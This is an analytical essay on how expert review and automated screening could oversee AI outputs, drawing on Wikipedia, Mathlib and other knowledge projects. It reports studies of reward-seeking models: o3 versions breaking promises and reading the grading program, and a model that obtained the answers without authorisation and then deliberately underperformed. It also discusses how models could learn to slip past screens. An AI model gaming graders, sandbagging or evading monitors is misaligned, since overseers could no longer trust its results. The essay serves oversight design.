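| Citizendium | Expert editors | After publication | Errors in at least 14% of approved articles | 113 approved articles by August 2009 | Registration and too few members | Seven active members in a month of 2015 | Weak on error rates, moderate on growth |
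| Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy | Specialists | Before publication | Excellent reputation, no error count | About 64 new entries a year | Specialists' time | Not reported | Moderate; one success |
| Wikipedia, open editing | Anyone | After publication | 3.9 mistakes per science article, against Britannica's 2.9 | About 1,500 new articles a day in 2005 | Editors to check changes | Share of good newcomers who stayed fell from 25.6% to 11.7% | Strong on the decline, weaker on its cause |
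| FlaggedRevs | Trusted volunteers | Before publication | Far fewer visible bad edits | Median wait of two hours in German, 13 days in Russian | Reviewers' spare time | Fewer edits from people without accounts | Moderate; 17 editions, no comparison group |
| Articles for Creation | Volunteers, often outside their subject | Before publication | Keeps out the worst drafts | About 12,000 accepted a year | A few busy reviewers; unfinished drafts | No clear loss in the 2017 trial | Moderate |
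| Swiss-Prot | Paid curators | Before an entry counts as reviewed | Fewer errors than automatic databases | 8,000 to 10,000 papers a year | Curators' time | Not reported | Moderate; staff supplied most figures |
| ClinVar | Laboratories, then expert panels | After publication | One panel changed 21 of 47 records, mostly slightly | 5,161 panel verdicts in about ten years | Setting up panels | Not reported | Weak on overall accuracy |
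| Cochrane Crowd | Trained volunteers, with resolvers for disputes | Before entry in the register | Found 98% to 99.7% of trials | Over eight million judgments by 2022 | Resolvers | Probably under 5% of members active in a year | Strong for one narrow task |
| Grokipedia | A language model | Before publication | Nobody has compared its decisions with experts' | Median decision in three minutes | Dependence on one company | Not measured | Strong on the halt, weak on quality |
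| Humanity's Last Exam | People with graduate degrees | Before release | Experts dispute 15% or more of answers | 2,500 questions from 13,000 candidates | Time to solve each question | Not applicable | Moderate |
| Community Notes | Volunteers who usually disagree | Before most users see a note | 97% of 205 COVID-19 notes accurate | 9.4% of notes rated helpful | Raters and agreement | 31% of recent new authors still writing after a year | Moderate |

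Projects in which an expert approved every item before publication either closed early or stayed small. The projects that handled hundreds of thousands of items left most of the work to software or to people without credentials. This does not prove that the division of labour made the larger projects succeed, because they differ from the others in many ways, but it is a reasonable starting point for a design.

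### Where the comparison with AI fails

Models do not leave when reviewers reject their work, so the findings on attrition apply only to the people who review AI outputs. This makes a developer's job harder, because models keep adding to the queue when discouraged authors would stop. The developer also has to find and train reviewers separately, whereas Wikipedia recruits them from among its authors. Losing a few experienced reviewers could do as much damage as it would at Articles for Creation, where a few volunteers do much of the work.

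Open editing also relies on many readers to notice mistakes. But often only one person sees a chatbot's answer, and that person may have asked because they did not know the answer themselves.

People also cannot always correct a mistake later. A wrong date in an article misleads readers until somebody changes it, but if an AI agent mistakenly sends a payment or deletes a database, finding the mistake the next day may not help.

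Copies of the same model tend to repeat the same mistake, unlike Wikipedia's many editors, who make many unrelated ones. This helps the developer, because a bad output found by an expert probably points to others like it.

### Models that learn what the grader wants

Some people disguise advertising to get it past Wikipedia's reviewers, but few volunteers systematically study what reviewers will approve. Training can teach a model to study its reviewers this way. In reinforcement learning, an automated grader scores the model's outputs, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, nobody can tell from behaviour alone whether the model is pursuing the developers' goals or high scores.

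*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two by giving copies of a model opposite beliefs. The researchers trained one copy on thousands of invented memos, articles and other documents saying that the grader rewards finishing a task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to complete a programming task.

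A late version of OpenAI's o3 model broke the promise 87% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, but only 9% when it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version from the same training run, the figures were 40% and 24%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points as training continued.

These versions had received no safety training, so the rates may not apply to released products. The researchers checked their method on three models deliberately trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model was trained to please. The result is good evidence that training can make a model's honesty depend on what it expects a grader to reward.

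Højmark and colleagues also cite an Anthropic report of a model that gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious". An audit that a model can recognise may therefore measure only how the model behaves during audits. Auditors can reduce this problem by randomly sampling outputs that the model has already produced in ordinary use.

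### One day of outputs

Suppose a system produces 100,000 outputs a day, of which 0.5% are bad, and the available experts can judge 1,200. If they choose at random, they cover 1.2% of the outputs and find about six of the 500 bad ones.

Suppose a first screen, done by software or trained generalists, catches 90% of the bad outputs and wrongly flags 0.5% of the good ones.

| | Bad | Good | Total |
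|---|---|---|---|
| All outputs | 500 | 99,500 | 100,000 |
| Flagged for experts | 450 | 498 | 948 |
| Passed | 50 | 99,002 | 99,052 |

If the experts recognise every bad output they see, they now find 450, or 75 times as many as before. They also have about 250 judgments left over.

This screen would have to be very good. *ORES* (Halfaker and Geiger, 2020) describes a service that scores edits for Wikipedia's volunteers. At ten edits a minute, reviewing the 290,000 daily edits to all language editions would take people 483 hours a day. Halfaker and Geiger estimate that a reasonable program can cut this to 48 hours and still show people almost all the most blatant vandalism.

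Less obvious damage is harder to catch. In a test, one ORES program for the English Wikipedia caught 55% of damaging edits and wrongly flagged 3.8% of good ones. A screen with the same error rates would send about 4,070 of the 100,000 outputs to the experts, more than three times what they can judge, and would still miss 223 bad ones. Its operators could make it flag fewer outputs, but then it would miss more bad ones.

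Good outputs are so common that false alarms account for much of the workload. If the better screen wrongly flagged 1% of good outputs instead of 0.5%, the experts would receive 1,445 items a day and fall behind. The screen's training data affects its false alarm rate. Kuo and colleagues warn against treating past decisions as the correct answers, because Wikipedia's editors also revert edits for reasons other than damage.

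Growth would use up the spare capacity quickly. If the number of outputs rose by 30% a year and the error rates stayed the same, flagged items alone would exceed 1,200 a day within 11 months. Naito calculates that even a permanent 95% cut in the reviewers' load would delay overload by only 11.4 years at that rate of growth. The developer would eventually have to improve the model or the screen, add experts, or limit the volume.

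### Looking for what the screen missed

The experts could spend their remaining 250 judgments each day on a random sample of the 99,052 outputs that passed. They would find an average of 0.13 of that day's 50 missed outputs, or about one every eight days.

On most days they would find no bad outputs. From that they could conclude, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 1.2% of the passed outputs are bad, when the true share is 0.05%. A share of 1.2% would be almost 1,200 bad outputs, more than twice as many as the system produces. One clean sample therefore does not show that the screen is working, because even if the screen passed everything, a sample of 250 would contain no bad outputs more than a quarter of the time.

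Adding up the results over a week makes a failed screen much easier to detect. In 1,750 judgments, the experts would expect to find about one bad output if the screen works and about nine if it has failed completely.

Suppose instead that training teaches the model to write bad outputs that the screen tends to pass, and the share of bad outputs it catches falls from 90% to 50%. The experts' queue shrinks from 948 to 748 items, and they find 250 bad outputs instead of 450. The screen now misses 250 bad outputs instead of 50, but the shorter queue and lower count could make the model seem to have improved. The random sample would find about four bad outputs a week instead of one, which is a warning, but a noisy one. The developer should keep the sample's verdicts out of training so that the model doesn't learn to pass this check too.

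Another difficulty is that people check less carefully when errors are rare and miss a disproportionate share of them, according to research Naito cites. In the random sample, only about one output in 2,000 is bad. If the pipeline mixed these outputs with the flagged ones without marking which are which, more than a third of the outputs reviewers see would be bad.

Staff can measure the screen much faster with planted test cases. If they add 100 outputs they know are bad, a working screen should flag about 90, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Software can remove most of the flagged test cases before they reach the experts and leave a few to test whether the experts are paying attention.

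However, planted cases contain only mistakes that somebody thought of. A screen could catch 90% of them and still miss most of the real failures, so planted cases cannot replace the random sample. Some of the best planted cases will be variations on bad outputs found in the random sample.

Experts can also check outputs more often where a mistake would do the most harm. Suppose 5,000 of the passed outputs concern medicine or money, and these include 30 of the 50 bad outputs that were missed. If the experts spend 200 of their 250 judgments on this group, they will find about 1.2 bad outputs a day, nearly ten times as many as before.

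To estimate the total number missed, the experts have to weight each bad output they find by the number of outputs it represents. One found in the medical and financial group counts as 25, and one found in the rest counts as about 1,900. A single finding in the rest would make that day's estimate far too high, so they would need several weeks of results for a stable figure.

Choosing these groups by topic and possible harm is safer than choosing them by the model's confidence, which predicted its mistakes poorly in Xu and colleagues' study.

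### Applying one verdict to many outputs

Suppose the 50 outputs missed each day come from five recurring faults, each responsible for ten. Random sampling turns up its first bad output after about eight days, when the fault behind it has affected about 80. An expert who identifies that fault can help write a rule that finds the others and flags new ones, instead of correcting only the sampled output.

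Rules can also reduce the expert queue. If they settle 40% of the flagged outputs, they free about 380 expert judgments a day, enough to increase the random sample from 250 to about 630.

Propagation also repeats mistakes, so each automatic decision needs a record of the rule behind it, as in UniProt. Experts need to check a sample of each rule's decisions. If they check 20 and find no mistakes, the rule's error rate could still be as high as 14%, so a rule that settles thousands of outputs needs a larger sample. When the developer releases a new model, its outputs may match an old rule for different reasons, so experts should check the rule again.

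### Holding actions that nobody can undo

The design so far is acceptable only if people can tolerate 50 bad outputs a day until somebody finds them. That may be true of clumsy summaries, but not of large payments. The system should hold irreversible actions until a person approves them, even if the screen finds nothing wrong.

If 200 of the day's outputs are irreversible actions, approving them all takes most of the experts' spare time and leaves about 50 judgments for the random sample. The experts would not have time to approve a thousand. The developer can often reduce the number by making actions reversible for a while, so that they no longer need approval in advance. For example, an email can wait in an outbox for an hour, and deleted files can stay recoverable for a month.

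The software that carries out a model's actions should decide which ones to hold for review, based on a fixed list of action types. If the decision were left to the model, a model that had learned to seek reward might describe a risky action as routine. Held actions also need reviewers with time to spare, or they will wait as long as edits do on the Russian Wikipedia.

None of the knowledge projects tested holds on irreversible actions, so this part of the design relies on reasoning more than evidence.

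### What Mathlib leaves to people

Experts can cover more outputs if software first checks everything that has a mechanical test. Naito's argument about overloaded reviewers explicitly excludes fields where such a test can establish that an output is correct. One such field is mathematics written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. Lean's main library, Mathlib, which began in 2017 and has about 1.9 million lines of definitions and proofs, still has a long queue for human review.

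*Growing Mathlib* (Baanen, Ballard and colleagues, 2025) describes how review is divided between software and people. Lean checks the proofs, and smaller programs check style, such as line length. People judge whether a definition is general enough, where a result belongs and whether others will be able to build on it. Anyone may comment on a submission, and experienced reviewers can recommend it, but one of about 30 maintainers must approve it. About a third of accepted submissions had a reviewer's recommendation first. Rothgang, in *Growing mathlib*, counts 650 contributors and 53 reviewers, 26 of whom are maintainers.

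People also have to check that a theorem means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, gives a two-line example that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem. The example is false because Lean's natural numbers include zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean would reject any proof of it, but cannot detect when somebody has proved a true statement other than the one they meant.

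In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many of them with Lean code. Xena reports that in about 38 of the 290 cases with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, and some of this code proves substantial intermediate results. But a reader who saw only that the code had passed Lean's check could have wrongly concluded that it proved the main theorem.

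This division of labour can greatly reduce the amount of reading. In an AI-generated proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the file with the final statement draws on more than 250,000 lines of code, but only about 5,600 of them, roughly 2%, contain the definitions that give the statement its meaning. Even so, the post's author had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the part that defines the sporadic groups. The proof is strong evidence that the definitions are right, since a badly stated classification would probably be false.

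*MathlibPR* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2026) cites a project roadmap that describes the review queue as the main limit on Mathlib's growth. About 300 submissions were waiting for review, with a median wait of around two weeks. The total number of open submissions, which also includes those waiting for changes from their authors, was just under 2,000 in September 2025, according to the Lean community's *How to contribute to mathlib*.

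AI has made it easy to write far more code. In February 2026, *Potentially useful results from an AI-assisted formalization* (Paris, 2026) offered the community a selection from about 28,800 lines that a group of AI agents had written, without claiming that the code met Mathlib's standards. One person's experiment had produced the equivalent of 1.5% of the library. Mathlib's guidelines require contributors to disclose AI use and to understand and vouch for all their code. As of March 2026, the guidelines stated that AI-written code missed the library's standards "by a large margin", and that submissions from people unwilling to learn Lean took more of maintainers' effort than they were worth.

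It is less certain how much AI has lengthened the queue. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Thoughts on AI Formal Codebase Maintenance*, blames AI for part of the growth but could not find figures that track this over time. Godot (2026), a project that makes free game-building software, also reports that AI contributions have worsened its backlog, but attributes a large part of the problem to having too few qualified reviewers.

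AI reviewers did not yet work well enough in Xie and colleagues' tests. OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, approved 92% of the versions that Mathlib had accepted, but rejected only 12% of those that were later revised or never got in. All of these versions had already passed the automatic checks. A screen like this would let through most of the submissions it was supposed to stop. The 12% figure probably understates Codex's ability, since some of the revised versions may have been good enough, and newer models may do better.

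Kim Morrison and Johan Commelin, two prominent members of the Lean community, have proposed a separate library called "merely true". It would accept any AI-written proof that passed automatic checks, without human review, much as UniProt puts unreviewed proteins in TrEMBL. Both also contributed to *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), which warns that formalising everything too quickly would probably do lasting damage. According to *Formalize all of mathematics, but do it right* (Alonso, 2026), they would rather discard poor AI code and rewrite it with AI's help than clean it up. The proposal is compatible with the warning because a clumsy definition does much less harm in a separate library than in one that thousands of later proofs depend on.

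DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object to the whole approach and call OpenAI's release "industrial pollution". They argue that a theorem becomes shared knowledge only after people have read, criticised and used it, and that human attention is too scarce to do this for hundreds of unread papers. Their argument is unconvincing about truth, since a theorem that Lean has checked is proved whether or not anyone reads it, but it fairly describes why Mathlib still needs reviewers.

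A team that reviews AI outputs could copy Mathlib's division of labour. Software can run tests, recalculate sums and confirm that a quotation appears in its source. Experts can judge whether the tests cover what the user asked for and whether the result is useful. The model should not have access to the tests. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 looked for the grading program and read it in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking.

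### When every output needs an expert

A hospital might reject this design because it lets 50 bad outputs through every day, and argue that some kinds of output need an expert's approval every time, whatever it costs. Naito supports part of this argument, noting that the number of serious failures matters in such fields, not the rate. If the error rate halves while the volume grows tenfold, there are five times as many failures.

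The cost can be lower than it sounds. Suppose an expert review costs $50 and catches 90% of bad outputs. Among outputs that have passed the screen, about 0.05% are bad. Reviewing all of them is then worthwhile if each bad output would do more than about $110,000 of harm:

50 / (0.0005 × 0.9) ≈ 110,000

A large bank transfer or a decision about surgery could easily meet this condition, but a restaurant recommendation would not. If people can reverse the action with little effort, the harm is smaller and the case for a full gate is weaker.

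A gate also requires an expert who can recognise a bad output in the time available. Many disputed answers got into Humanity's Last Exam without full checks. If no available expert can judge an output, requiring a signature adds little safety, and it would be better not to use the AI system for that purpose.

The volume of outputs also has to fit the experts' time. If each judgment takes six minutes, 1,200 judgments a day take 120 hours of work. Spreading those hours over 100,000 outputs would leave about four seconds for each. An operator who wants experts to properly review every output before release can therefore release at most 1,200 a day, or 600 if each needs approval from two experts.

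Some institutions can accept such a limit. Naito gives the example of AI-assisted diagnosis, where the number of outputs depends on the number of patients and the hospital can plan its staffing around it. The objection is right for uses like this, where the harm is severe and hard to reverse, experts can recognise it, and the operator will reduce the volume before it reduces the time for each review. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has similarly kept a full gate for about three decades by limiting its scope.
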